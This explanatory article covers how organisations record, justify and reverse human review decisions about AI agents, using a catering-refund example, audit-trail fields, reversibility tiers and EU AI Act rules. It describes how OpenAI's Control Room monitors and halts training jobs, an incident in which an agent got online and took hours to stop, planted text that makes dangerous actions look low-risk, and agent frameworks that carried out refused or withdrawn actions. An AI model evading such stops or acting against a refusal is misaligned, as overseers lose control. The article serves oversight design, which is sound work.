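# Recording, justifying and reversing human decisions in AI oversight

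## Human review decisions, audit trails and reversal

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people watch what an AI system does and step in when something goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and divides it into monitoring and intervening. Between monitoring and intervening, somebody decides whether an output, an account or a proposed action should stand. A *review decision* is a human's recorded judgment about what an AI system did, what it proposes to do, or what people used it for. The *reviewer* is the person who makes the first review decision on a case.

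Reviewers sometimes overlook faulty outputs, fail to intervene effectively or, as Gaube and colleagues point out, add errors and biases of their own. An organisation that relies on reviewers therefore needs to know afterwards what each of them decided and why, and needs a way to change a decision that turns out to be wrong.

### Kinds of review decision

Many review decisions concern AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. An agent can edit files, send messages or move money, so developers often build it to stop and ask before it does something risky. Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, advises customers in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* to pause high-risk operations until a human has reviewed them, and to log each approval with the time and the reviewer's identity. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* includes large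 refunds among the decisions that an agent should hand to a person, according to the summary in BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*. If agents paused before every action, reviewers would soon approve without looking, which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call "approval fatigue" in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*.

Other reviewers judge an output the system has already produced. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, an AI tool reads head scans, highlights suspect regions and estimates the probability of a bleed. Oversight software can flag a possible misdiagnosis. A radiologist then looks at the scan, decides the tool is wrong and changes the report.

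A review decision can also concern a user of the system. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, suspends or closes accounts that break its rules, and its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026. At that volume, many of the bans presumably rely on automatic detection, and a ban counts as a review decision only if a person judged the case.

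Finally, someone has to sign off a release, deciding that a new system or version may go into use. Under PIC/S's *Annex 11*, a draft revision of the European rules for computer systems in drug factories, a company must approve a system's test results before using the system. It may approve the system conditionally if some acceptance criteria were missed, but it must document why the faults will not affect the manufacturing process or product quality, and the report must state clearly that the approval is conditional.

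### A running example

An invented company serves as an example here and in later sections. It sells catering equipment online and uses an AI agent for customer service. The agent answers routine questions on its own, but holds riskier actions, such as closing an account or paying a large refund, until a reviewer approves or refuses them. Reviewers judge 10,000 held actions a month, or roughly 480 each working day.

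One of these actions is a refund of 4,200 dollars. A restaurant owner writes that an oven arrived broken, and the agent proposes a refund and attaches the owner's photographs. A reviewer reads the agent's summary and approves, and the payment goes out that afternoon. Two weeks later, a colleague checking deliveries notices that the company had already sent the restaurant a working replacement, so the refund was wrong.

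### Logs and audit trails

The reviewer may not have been careless. They may have missed the delivery record on the screen, or the agent's summary may have left it out. The colleague can find out only if the company kept the right records.

A *log* is a raw, usually automatic record of events in a system. *Audit Trails*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reproduces some typical entries, including one that records the date, the time, the name of a machine and the user who restarted it. For the refund, the company's log might contain one line for the agent's request, one for the reviewer's click on "approve" and one for the payment. Even if all three lines were accurate, the colleague would not know from them what the reviewer had seen.

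An *audit trail* is a set of linked records from which an outsider can reconstruct who decided what, on what information, and with what effect. The links matter most here. The glossary entry *audit trail* from ATIS, a telecommunications standards body, includes the phrase "a logical path linking a sequence of events". The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for payment cards, says the trail should be independently verifiable and run from the start of a transaction to its final result. In the refund case, the trail would link the agent's proposal to the summary and photographs as the reviewer saw them, then to the reviewer's name and reasons, the payment, and the colleague's later finding.

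Drug laboratories show why audit trails need this detail. A chemist who tests a sample by chromatography, a method that separates a mixture into its components, can reprocess the data so that the peaks on the resulting chart look smaller or larger. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) therefore calls for the trail to include the user's name, the date and time, the settings and the details of any reprocessing, with a justification for the change. If the laboratory later rejects a test result for good reason, the rejected figures stay in the file with the report that explains the rejection. Corrections to human review decisions should likewise sit beside the original entry and leave it legible.

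Common usage is looser than these definitions. The payment-card council treats "audit log" and "audit trail" as synonyms, and the NIST chapter applies "audit trail" to any series of records of computer events. For agents, it helps to distinguish the terms. Sharma and Shah (2026), who propose a structure for agent software in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, observe that audit logs may show an agent's calls to other software but not why it made them or who authorised them. The problem is worse when one agent delegates part of a task to another, because even a complete list of calls may not show who authorised each one.

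Raw logs are still necessary because an agent's own account of its work can be misleading. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that auditors compare an agent's summaries with the log of what it did. If the company's reviewer had been able to make that comparison, they might have noticed the missing delivery record before the payment.

### Override, reversal and undoing

An *override* is a human decision to set aside an AI system's output or proposed action, as when a reviewer refuses a refund that an agent proposed. A *reversal* is a decision that replaces an earlier human review decision, as when the reviewer approves the refund and a colleague later rules that the reviewer should have refused it. A company that counts the two together learns little about how human judgments differ from the AI's or from each other. Legal language does not always follow this distinction. The EU's AI Act expects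 overseers of high-risk systems to be able to "override" or "reverse" an output, and both would be overrides in the sense used here.

*Undoing* a decision means removing its effects. The colleague's reversal changes the company's official answer, but the 4,200 dollars stay in the restaurant's bank account. The company can ask for the money back or send a bill for the second oven. Either would be a *compensating action*, a new action that offsets an effect nobody can erase. Refunds and correction notices are common examples.

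Reversing a decision may not undo its effects, and the harm that remains can be much greater than in a disputed payment. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) describes the case of Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman who spent about six months in custody over bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited before her arrest. Most of the details come from her lawsuit against the city of Fargo and one of its detectives. The complaint alleges that the thief used a fake identity card and that facial recognition software linked the picture on it to a photograph from Lipps's social media. In FOX 29's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*, her attorney says an officer then looked through her social media, considered the match good enough and obtained an arrest warrant.

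Police arrested Lipps in July 2025. Bank records eventually showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the thefts, the authorities dropped the charges, and she left jail on Christmas Eve. In the terms used here, dropping the charges reversed the officer's decision. By then, the complaint alleges, she had lost her home, car and other belongings, and the reversal brought none of them back. The warrant may not have caused all of these losses, because she spent several of those months in a Tennessee jail while the authorities there dealt with unrelated alleged probation violations. Still, no later decision could return the time she spent in custody in North Dakota. By suing for 10 million dollars, she is in effect demanding a compensating action.

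### Appeal and random re-review

Somebody has to notice a wrong decision before anyone can reverse it. One way to find such a decision is through an *appeal*, in which an affected person or a colleague asks for a second look at a review decision. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that the owner of a suspended Claude account can log in and fill out a form, and Anthropic's safeguards team can then look into the suspension. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic counted 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans. The *overturn rate* is the share of decided appeals that end in reversal. If all 42,000 reversals came from those 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic had decided every appeal, the rate would be about 11 percent.

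Appeals bring up only the cases that somebody chose to contest. Anthropic received about one appeal for every 29 bans, and the overturn rate does not directly measure how many of the other 28 were wrong. In the refund case, the customer who received 4,200 dollars by mistake had no reason to complain, and the company learned of the error because a colleague happened to be looking at deliveries.

In *random re-review*, a second reviewer judges a random sample of decisions afresh, whether or not anyone complained. If the company samples 200 of its 10,000 decisions each month, there is only a 2 percent chance that the sample includes the oven refund, so this is a poor way to catch a particular mistake. It is a much better way to estimate how many mistakes there are, because wrong approvals and wrong refusals are equally likely to be sampled.

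### Where the practices come from

These practices are older than AI. Accountants have long traced figures in the books back to the documents behind them, and drug regulators extended the practice to laboratory and factory records. *FDA issues draft guidance data integrity and compliance with CGMP*, a note by the law firm Duane Morris on an earlier version of the FDA guidance, quotes the regulator's description of an audit trail as the "who, what, when, and why" of a record. Explaining a decision to the person it affects owes more to public law, which in many countries requires public bodies to give reasons so that people can understand and challenge decisions. The process for appealing an account suspension comes from online platforms, which had to deal with complaints about deleted posts and closed accounts before AI companies did.

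### What is in dispute

An organisation that takes review decisions seriously has to record them, justify them and allow their reversal. In their template for planning human oversight, Gaube and colleagues already ask for a record of the rationale, for accountability and audit. But each of these tasks may also influence the decision itself. One method Mitchell and colleagues discuss is having reviewers write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. This gives auditors a record to examine and is also meant to keep the recommendation from influencing the reviewer's judgment.

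Reversal corrects some mistakes, but people disagree about how the prospect of it affects the first decision. A reviewer who knows that a colleague may reopen the oven case might take another minute to look up the delivery record. The same reviewer might instead approve quickly, assuming that somebody else will catch any error. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring, they found a similar risk that, with two people formally in charge of oversight, neither might end up responsible. Fear of being overruled could also make reviewers defensive, so that they write long justifications or pass every awkward case to a manager.

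Customers contest refusals and hardly ever contest approvals, so a reviewer who dislikes being overturned has a reason to approve. This may shift the reviewer's *decision threshold*, which is how much evidence a reviewer wants before choosing one answer over the other. The threshold is separate from the reviewer's ability to tell good claims from bad ones. For example, two reviewers may be equally good at spotting dubious claims, but one refuses a refund when the chance that the claim is false seems higher than 30 percent, and the other only when it seems higher than 70 percent. The second reviewer will approve more refunds, face fewer appeals and pay out more money by mistake. Someone who looked only at the number of reversals could easily conclude that the second reviewer was better.

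Researchers have seldom tested these effects on people who review AI systems. Most of the evidence comes from content moderators, judges, public officials, doctors and sports referees. Their work resembles that of the company's reviewers in some respects, but a judge who has weeks to consider a case and writes a published opinion works under very different conditions from a reviewer with hundreds of held actions in the queue.

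## Sorting decisions by what can be undone

Someone at the catering company had to decide which of the agent's actions should wait for a reviewer. The right choice depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do, how much of the effect the company could undo, and how long it would have to do so.

### Stakes, recovery and time

High stakes and irreversibility do not always go together. Nobody can unsend an email with the wrong opening hours, but the mistake does little harm. If the agent deletes the order database, the company may restore every record from a backup and still lose a day's sales. For this reason, *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes its scale of reversibility for agent actions as a supplement to judgments about severity and authorisation.

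*Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate ordinary software by clicking and typing, distinguishes reversible, compensatable and irreversible actions. An agent can untick a box on a form it has not yet submitted. If it sends a notification by mistake, it can send a cancellation, although people may already have acted on the first message. It cannot restore a deleted account archive or reverse a completed financial settlement. *Revisable by Design* (2026) also classes an action as irreversible if a remedy exists but is prohibitively expensive.

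The same action can be reversible in one organisation and irreversible in another. *Can You Undo It?* describes reversibility as a "declared recovery contract", in which the organisation that deploys the agent declares how it would recover from an action and supplies the backups and recovery commands. A program sorts each proposed action into one of five classes, R0 to R4, and by default requests human approval for classes R2 to R4. A low class that relies on a saved copy is correct only as long as the organisation actually saves that copy.

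Decisions also become harder to undo with time. The company can cancel an approved refund at no cost until the payment leaves its account. For some weeks afterwards it has a fair chance of getting the money back if it asks, but a year later the restaurant may have closed. Wrong refusals also become harder to put right. A reviewer can approve the refund a week later, but a restaurant that could not afford another oven in the meantime will have lost a week's trade.

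### Published tier schemes

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends sorting agent actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. The agent carries out low-risk, reversible actions on its own. It also goes ahead with medium-risk actions but notifies an operator. It waits for explicit approval before taking any high-risk or irreversible action.

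Taken literally, that "or" puts many harmless actions in the top tier. Every message the catering agent sends is irreversible, including the one about opening hours. A company that follows the scheme has to decide how low the stakes must be before an irreversible action can go in a lower tier.

Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026), in *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*, propose a similar scheme for agents that help financial firms respond to cyberattacks. Lookups, summaries and other reversible groundwork need no approval. An analyst must countersign medium-impact actions, reversible steps to contain an attack, and drafts of notices to regulators. If an action is severe, hard to reverse or legally binding, or affects customers, a named person must approve it and record a justification. The main difference from AWS's scheme, which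 lets middle-tier actions proceed, is that the agent must wait for an analyst to agree to them.

Such a stop might do harm in their worked example, where an email that appears to impersonate a client requests a transfer of 184,000 euros. The agent gives this diagnosis a confidence of 0.71 and recommends holding the payment and drafting a notice to the regulator. Both steps are reversible, yet the agent has to wait for a countersignature. If the payment could go out while the analyst is away, waiting is riskier than acting, and it would make more sense for the agent to hold the payment at once and notify the analyst.

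The sources also disagree about who should assign the tier. In the design by Fatouros and colleagues, the main AI agent assigns it based on the action's type, severity and reversibility, and on the agent's own confidence. AWS, in its security guidance, warns against relying on a language model that reads the same untrusted material as the request, because an attacker could plant text that makes a dangerous action look low-risk. It recommends fixed rules, with a model's opinion as an optional extra. Its baseline requires no approval for reading data, one reviewer for a low-risk change, and stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. This is more cautious than AWS's three-tier scheme, which lets an agent make low-risk, reversible changes without approval.

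Even reading data can have irreversible effects. An agent that shows a patient's records to the wrong person has changed nothing in the database, but that person has seen them. A scheme based only on changes to stored data would miss this kind of harm.

None of these schemes comes with evidence that it reduces errors. AWS reports no measurements. Fatouros and colleagues have planned a test of whether their system sends actions to the right tier and have set a pass mark, but they have not yet run the test.

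### How common irreversible actions are

Whether an organisation can review every irreversible action depends on how many there are. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough estimate. Anthropic used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls, which are single requests by an agent to use a piece of software, sampled from customers who build products on its Claude models. Only 0.8 percent, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as emailing a customer. About 80 percent of all the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement, and 73 percent appeared to have a human in the loop. The true share with a human in the loop is probably lower, because Anthropic's researchers found that Claude sometimes classified calls as having human involvement when they had none.

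Even if few calls are irreversible, they can affect a large share of jobs. If a job takes 100 calls, and each has an independent 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, about 55 percent of such jobs will include at least one irreversible call. Irreversible calls probably cluster in certain kinds of work, which would lower that figure. The sample also gives extra weight to jobs with many steps, such as programming, in which an agent may edit the same files repeatedly.

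Anthropic could not tell real actions from tests or see what happened after a call left its systems. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, when software engineering made up nearly half of the calls. Anthropic expected agents to spread into fields where mistakes have worse consequences. The 0.8 percent is therefore a poor guide to any particular company. A customer-service agent, which often writes to customers, would have a far higher share.

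### Reviewing first or undoing later

An organisation can review an agent's actions beforehand or undo the bad ones afterwards. To compare the costs of these policies with invented numbers, suppose that 1 percent of the agent's proposed actions are bad and each does 10,000 dollars of harm. Without a check, the expected harm is 100 dollars per action. A review costs 15 dollars and catches 80 percent of the bad actions, which leaves 20 dollars of expected harm. Prior review therefore costs 15 + 20 = 35 dollars per action.

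Suppose instead that the agent acts immediately, and the company later finds 90 percent of the bad actions and recovers 95 percent of the harm from each one it finds. The expected cost is 100 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.95) = 14.50 dollars per action, less than half the cost of prior review. If the company can recover only 10 percent of the harm, the cost is 100 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.1) = 91 dollars, and prior review is much cheaper. The two policies cost the same when about 72 percent of the harm is recoverable.

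The 90 percent must include only errors that the company finds while it can still recover something. If half of the discoveries come too late, the company finds 45 percent of its errors in time, and the cost of undoing later rises from 14.50 to 57.25 dollars.

| Policy | Expected cost per action |
|---|---|
| No check | $100.00 |
| Review before acting | $35.00 |
| Act first, 95% of harm recoverable | $14.50 |
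| Act first, 95% recoverable, but half of the discoveries come too late | $57.25 |
| Act first, 10% of harm recoverable | $91.00 |

In general, let *p* be the share of bad actions, *H* the harm each one does, *c* the cost of a review and *s* the share of bad actions that a review catches. Prior review then costs *c* + *pH*(1 − *s*) per action. If *d* is the share of bad actions found in time and *r* the recoverable share of the harm, acting first costs *pH*(1 − *dr*). Prior review can cost more than it saves. If a bad action did only 1,000 dollars of harm, prior review would cost 17 dollars per action, compared with 10 dollars for no check.

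The comparison omits several costs, and the largest may be monitoring. Finding 90 percent of errors afterwards and recovering the money both take staff and software. In the favourable case, acting first saves 20.50 dollars per action, so it is cheaper only if monitoring and repair cost less than that per action. The comparison also omits drawbacks of prior review, which makes honest customers wait longer and leads reviewers to refuse some good actions.

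The formula for acting first also assumes that the errors a company finds are as recoverable as the ones it misses, and that recovery does not depend on who made the claim. But an honest restaurant owner who receives both a refund and a new oven might call to point out the mistake, while a fraudster will say nothing and empty the account. An average also treats a hundred losses of 10,000 dollars as equal to one loss of a million, even though the single loss could put a small company out of business. Most organisations would want to review an action with such a worst case before taking it, even if the average favoured acting first.

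People who use AI agents for programming seem more willing to let them act without approving each step as they gain experience. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let it run this way in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. Letting the agent act first may be reasonable in software, where a programmer can test the result and compare it with the previous version before releasing it. It would make less sense for refunds, where the first sign of a mistake may be a missing payment.

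### Ways to keep a decision reversible

An organisation can partly control how much of a decision it can undo. The simplest method is a *holding period*, a delay between the decision and its effect. The catering company could approve a refund on Monday and pay it on Wednesday, and until then anyone could cancel it without losing money. The delay helps only if somebody uses it to check the decision. In the oven case, the colleague noticed the mistake after two weeks, so a two-day hold would have changed nothing unless the company had also compared pending refunds with deliveries during those two days. A hold also makes honest customers wait longer for their money.

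A *staged release* limits how many people a mistake can reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safeguards for a model in three settings: contained environments during research, use by OpenAI's own staff under close monitoring, and release to the public. Similarly, the catering company could give a new version of its agent 5 percent of customer conversations for the first week. If the version proposed bad refunds, the company would have fewer to correct. Staging works less well for faults that appear rarely or only at scale, since a small trial may not contain any.

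*Parallax* (2026), a proposed security design for agents, includes a component that saves a *snapshot*, a copy of the system's current state, before the agent overwrites or deletes a file, alters a configuration or writes to a database. This would make nearly everything within the organisation's own systems recoverable. Snapshots can't undo emails, published messages or requests to other companies' systems, and *Parallax* recommends human approval for irreversible actions like these. Restoring a snapshot can also erase good work that other people have done since it was saved. *Can You Undo It?* leaves it to the deploying organisation to guard against this.

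When a decision has effects outside the organisation, usually the only remedy is a compensating action. The database paper "Sagas" (1987), by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, applies this idea to transactions that run too long for the database to lock out other users until they finish. It proposes splitting such a transaction into smaller steps, each with its own compensating step. If the fourth step fails, the system runs the compensating steps for the third, second and first, in that order. The compensation need not restore the exact earlier state. For example, cancelling a flight booking frees the seat, but another traveller may already have seen a full plane and booked elsewhere.

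Developers of AI agents have revived this approach. In 2024, Shishir Patil and colleagues proposed GoEX, a system for running agents' actions. They argued that people often find it easier to judge an action after seeing its result than to judge the proposal, provided the system can undo the action or confine the damage. *POLAR* (2026) describes two later examples. SagaLLM plans compensating actions when it plans the task and runs them in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions so that a separate "undo agent" can reverse them if a severity measure worsens.

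*POLAR* works out the recovery steps and shows them to the reviewer before anyone approves the action. In the oven case, the reviewer might have seen "ask the customer to return 4,200 dollars", which would have made clear how weak the remedy was. *Task-State Governance* similarly requires an undo screen to mark the effects it cannot reverse, so that people do not trust the undo button too much.

Approvals can go out of date. A reviewer who approves a refund on Monday relies on that day's delivery records, so the company could let the approval lapse if the agent has not acted by Friday, or if a new delivery appears on the account. Expiry matters more for standing approvals, in which a reviewer approves a pattern once and the agent repeats it without asking. AWS advises organisations to limit each standing approval to a specific command or resource, make it revocable, and either exclude higher-risk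 operations or have someone reconfirm them at set intervals. It advises against blanket approvals for a type of operation, because they remove human oversight from it.

An organisation also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. AWS recommends passing them to a second reviewer or using a safe default, typically blocking the action. Blocking is a sensible default when an agent requests permission to pay a refund, but it would be a bad one when an agent requests permission to stop a suspicious transfer.

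### Stopping a system in time

When an agent is doing something wrong, the overseer first has to stop it. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 14(4)(d) will require providers to design those systems so that overseers can disregard, override or reverse an output, though reversing it helps little if its effects are already permanent. Point (e) covers the ability to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure.

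Royce Priem raised this problem in a comment on *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a June 2026 post on Futurium, a discussion site run by the European Commission. Priem argues that most organisations can show that somebody overrode a system, but far fewer can show that the action was still reversible at that moment. Software has to record whether it was reversible at the time, because nobody can reliably reconstruct this months later. This is Priem's reading of the Act, not the Commission's, but the practical point is sound. If a doctor overrides a treatment recommendation after the patient has received the drug, the log shows that the doctor intervened, even though the override came too late to prevent the treatment.

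OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the company's central system, which tracks research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), explains how it works. Other models monitor the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and can raise an alert or pause the job. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it does not. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because that software keeps temporary copies of earlier permissions. If Control Room fails, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests for output until the service returns.

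Stopping a problem can take hours after someone notices it. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026, OpenAI staff acknowledged an alert within three minutes, but the training run continued until somebody ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. Even a fast halt only prevents further output and doesn't undo messages the model has already sent.

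### Effects that spread

Some mistakes cause others before anyone notices. Suppose a reviewer wrongly labels a fraudulent claim as genuine, and the catering company uses its reviewers' labels to train a model that screens later claims. Correcting the label takes a few seconds but does not change the trained model. To undo the mistake fully, the company would have to find every version of the model that learned from the label, retrain it or go back to an earlier version, and recheck the claims that the affected versions let through.

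Retraining a model early to correct a single label among thousands would waste money, and the company could reasonably wait for the next scheduled training. Early retraining may be worth the cost if one reviewer misread the refund policy and mislabelled claims for a month. In either case, the company can only choose sensibly if it knows where the labels were used.

Agents that store information between tasks can spread errors in the same way. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, identifies rollback, the ability to return to an earlier state, as the rarest capability it examines. It distinguishes three kinds of rollback: restoring a stored fact, compensating for a task that stopped halfway, and undoing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. The last is the hardest and rarest. Deleting a false note from an agent's memory is easy, but it does not recover refunds the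 agent paid because of it.

The survey traces much of the difficulty to missing records. If an agent does not record which stored facts it relied on when it acted, nobody can later list the decisions that a false fact affected. In the vast majority of the systems surveyed, an organisation that found a false fact would not know which decisions to repair.

### Checking that a decision took effect

Tiers, holding periods and withdrawals all rely on an agent acting when a reviewer approves and stopping when a reviewer refuses. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested this assumption and found several ways it fails.

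They divided it into two requirements. *Refusal safety* means that no refused effect occurs after the decision, and an effect that the system later reverses still counts as a breach. *Authorization completeness* means that the system carries out every approved action within a set limit, as long as the action is still possible, its conditions still hold and nobody has withdrawn the approval. At any moment, the outstanding work is every action that the latest decision authorised and the system has not yet completed. Both requirements need testing, because an agent that never acted would fully satisfy refusal safety.

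The first experiment tested the language models themselves, with GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 acting as customer-service agents in a simulated shop. Each model worked through 100 cases twice, once with an approval and once with a refusal, and the researchers checked the outcomes in the shop's records. No refused change occurred in the 300 runs with a refusal. The models completed 293 of the 300 runs with an approval. In one of the seven failures, GPT-6.1-Sol carried out an approved cancellation and then asked again about another action that already had approval. Some of the failures are defensible, such as one in which the model disclosed a price difference and asked for confirmation before making an exchange.

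A running list of approvals and completed work may reduce these lapses. When the researchers added one to the instructions, each model finished all 150 of its test runs, compared with between 474 and 494 of 500 runs with the original instructions. The two sets of runs covered different ranges of tasks, and the researchers treat the comparison as exploratory.

Much larger losses occurred in the software that pauses an agent for approval and then resumes it. CrewAI, one such framework, failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions after restoring paused tasks. It had stored the approvals and the business data correctly, but at certain points where a task branches, its scheduler no longer treated the approved step as unfinished. None of the 672 refused actions went ahead. After the researchers repaired a copy of the software, it completed all 672 approved actions. In Google's Agent Development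 Kit, the fault was in handling combined replies. When the user approved two parallel cancellations in one reply, the system carried out only one of them, in all three tasks and with all three models. It carried out both when the approvals arrived separately.

Both frameworks failed by doing too little, whereas a third, Agno, did too much. In a simulated bank, the user approved a transfer, then withdrew that approval and approved a different transfer. In all four test cases for each model, the first transfer went out anyway, because Agno acted on the stored approval before it processed the message withdrawing it. In another test, the user approved a transfer on condition that a certain reserve remained in the account. A second payment then reduced the reserve, and Agno still made the transfer in all four cases for each model.

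Finally, the researchers examined automated workflows that people had published for n8n, a tool for connecting software services. They selected 100 workflows with approval steps that they could interpret, and could properly compare approval with refusal in 59 of them. Four of the 59 carried out the action after the user clicked "Reject". Three of these never checked which answer the user had given (one replied to a customer, one queued a video and one published a social media post). The fourth followed its rejection path correctly but then recorded the status as "Approved", an error fixed by changing that word to "Pending".

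These proportions do not show how often approvals fail in ordinary use, as Deng and colleagues stress. They chose cases that seemed likely to expose problems, and the CrewAI figure comes from repeated runs of 42 proposals. All the effects took place in simulated or intercepted services. But the faults were in publicly available frameworks and workflows. A reviewer would have had no sign of most of them, because the approval screen would have looked the same whether or not the decision controlled anything.

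An entry that reads "rejected" therefore shows only what the reviewer chose, and the organisation has to look elsewhere to learn whether the agent complied. Deng and colleagues recommend comparing the decision with the agent's calls, what the software dispatched, and the final effect. If the agent never requested an approved action, the problem probably lies with the model or the information it received. If the agent made the request but it was then lost, the scheduler is the more likely cause. If an action took effect after the reviewer refused it, that suggests the workflow ignored the decision.

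The catering company could do a basic version of this every evening by matching its review decisions against its bank records. It would need to check both that each approved refund was paid and that each payment had a valid approval, because the first check alone would miss payments made after a refusal.

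## What the record of a decision should contain

The catering company compares its review decisions with its bank records every evening, so it needs records that show which payment each decision covered and whether the approval was still valid when the money left. An auditor reading the same records may ask whether reviewers look at anything besides the agent's summary, and a customer who did not get a refund may ask which rule the reviewer applied.

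### Fields and the questions they answer

A case number connects the customer's message, the agent's proposal, the review decision and the payment. Each decision also needs its own number, because one case can have several. Otherwise, someone who finds both an approval and a refusal for the same restaurant cannot tell whether the company changed its answer or handled two separate claims.

The record should identify the reviewer and the authority they had at the time. A name alone does not show whether the reviewer had permission to decide, because staff change jobs and managers change spending limits. In the agent software that Sharma and Shah propose, an agent that delegates part of a task can never pass on more authority than it received. Each handover also has an identifier that stays with the work, so a reader can trace an action back to the person who asked for it.

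The next field is the exact information shown to the reviewer, which is probably the hardest to recover later. The company needs a saved copy of what was on the screen, rather than a link to the customer's file, because the file will have changed by the time anyone follows the link. It also needs a note of anything the reviewer could have opened but did not. A colleague can then work out whether a careful reviewer would have reached the right answer. The company may need to train the reviewer or redesign the page if the crucial fact was on the screen, and needs to fix whatever prepared the page if the fact was missing.

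The record should include the AI's recommendation, so that a reader can tell whether the reviewer followed or overrode it. It should also include the agent's version number, so that if one version writes faulty summaries, the company can look up every decision that relied on them. Finally, it should identify the version of the company's policy that applied at the time. If the refund rules change in April, a colleague who checks a March decision in May should judge it by the March rules.

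The times at which the reviewer opened and decided the case give a rough idea of how much attention it received. They are more useful across many decisions than for any single one, where they are weak evidence because a case may sit open while the reviewer answers the phone, and some cases take only ten seconds to decide. Four reviewers who share 480 cases in an eight-hour day have four minutes for each. If one of them averages eight seconds per case, that reviewer is probably deciding most cases without looking at the photographs.

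The record should next state the decision, usually with room for the reviewer's reasons, and its scope: what exactly the reviewer approved, until when and on what conditions. In one test by Deng and colleagues, a bank transfer went out although the user's condition for it no longer held. Nobody can detect such a failure unless the record includes the condition.

The record should also show whether anyone could still undo the effect when the reviewer decided, and how. The company should record the actual effect in a separate field, using its bank or delivery data rather than the approval screen, because an agent may fail to carry out an approval or may ignore a refusal. If somebody reverses the decision, the original entry and the reversal should link to each other. Otherwise, someone who finds only the original approval would take it for the company's final answer.

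### The refund record

For the oven refund and its reversal, the full record might look like this:

| Field | Approval, 3 March | Reversal, 17 March |
|---|---|---|
| Case and decision | Case 7741, decision 1 | Case 7741, decision 2 |
| Reviewer and authority | Reviewer 14; may approve refunds up to $5,000 | Senior reviewer 3; may reverse any refund decision |
| Information shown | Agent's summary (saved copy), with no mention of a replacement oven; two photographs from the owner. Delivery page available but not opened | Everything in decision 1, plus the delivery page: working replacement delivered 26 February |
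| AI recommendation and version | Refund $4,200; agent version 3.2 | None |
| Policy version | Refund policy 7: refund or replacement, not both | Refund policy 7, in force on 3 March (policy 8 began on 10 March) |
| Opened and decided | 10:42:05 and 10:43:20 | 14:05:00 and 14:21:30 |
| Decision and scope | Approve this refund only, for payment by 6 March | Reverse decision 1; the right answer was to refuse |
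| Reason | "Photos show a broken door" | "Customer already had a working replacement" |
| Could the effect be undone? | Yes, at no cost until the 15:30 payment run; after that, only by asking the customer to repay | No; the money left 14 days earlier |
| Resulting effect | $4,200 paid at 15:30, bank reference 88213 | Repayment request sent at 14:30; nothing received yet |
| Links | Reversed by decision 2 (link added 17 March) | Reverses decision 1 |

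According to this record, the reviewer and the agent both contributed to the mistake. The reviewer never opened the delivery page, but the summary gave them no reason to. The company could remind reviewers to check deliveries. It could also search for other refunds that reviewers approved based on summaries from version 3.2, and may well find more money.

The original entry is unchanged except for a dated link to the reversal. The customer has not repaid anything yet, so someone will have to add another entry when the money arrives or the company stops trying to collect it.

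### What the EU's AI Act requires

European law does not require most of these fields. The AI Act's logging rules apply only to high-risk systems, such as tools for hiring or credit scoring, and an agent that handles refunds is unlikely to be one.

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks or substantial changes to the system, monitor it once it is on the market, and monitor its operation in the organisation that uses it. This leaves the choice of events largely to the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name.

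Article 12(3) is more specific, but it covers only remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in camera footage with a database. For these systems, the log must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and, under point (d), the identity of the people who verified the result. Point (d) supports a separate rule that normally requires two people to confirm a match. If a similar rule had applied in Fargo, the log would have had to identify whoever checked the facial recognition match that led to Angela Lipps's arrest.

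Article 12 does not require the logs of any other high-risk system to name the person who checked an output. An employer's hiring software could log each score it produces, as the Act requires, without recording which recruiter read the scores.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs they control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Neither article requires anyone to write down what a reviewer saw, so a deployer could keep every log for the full period and still have no audit trail of its review decisions.

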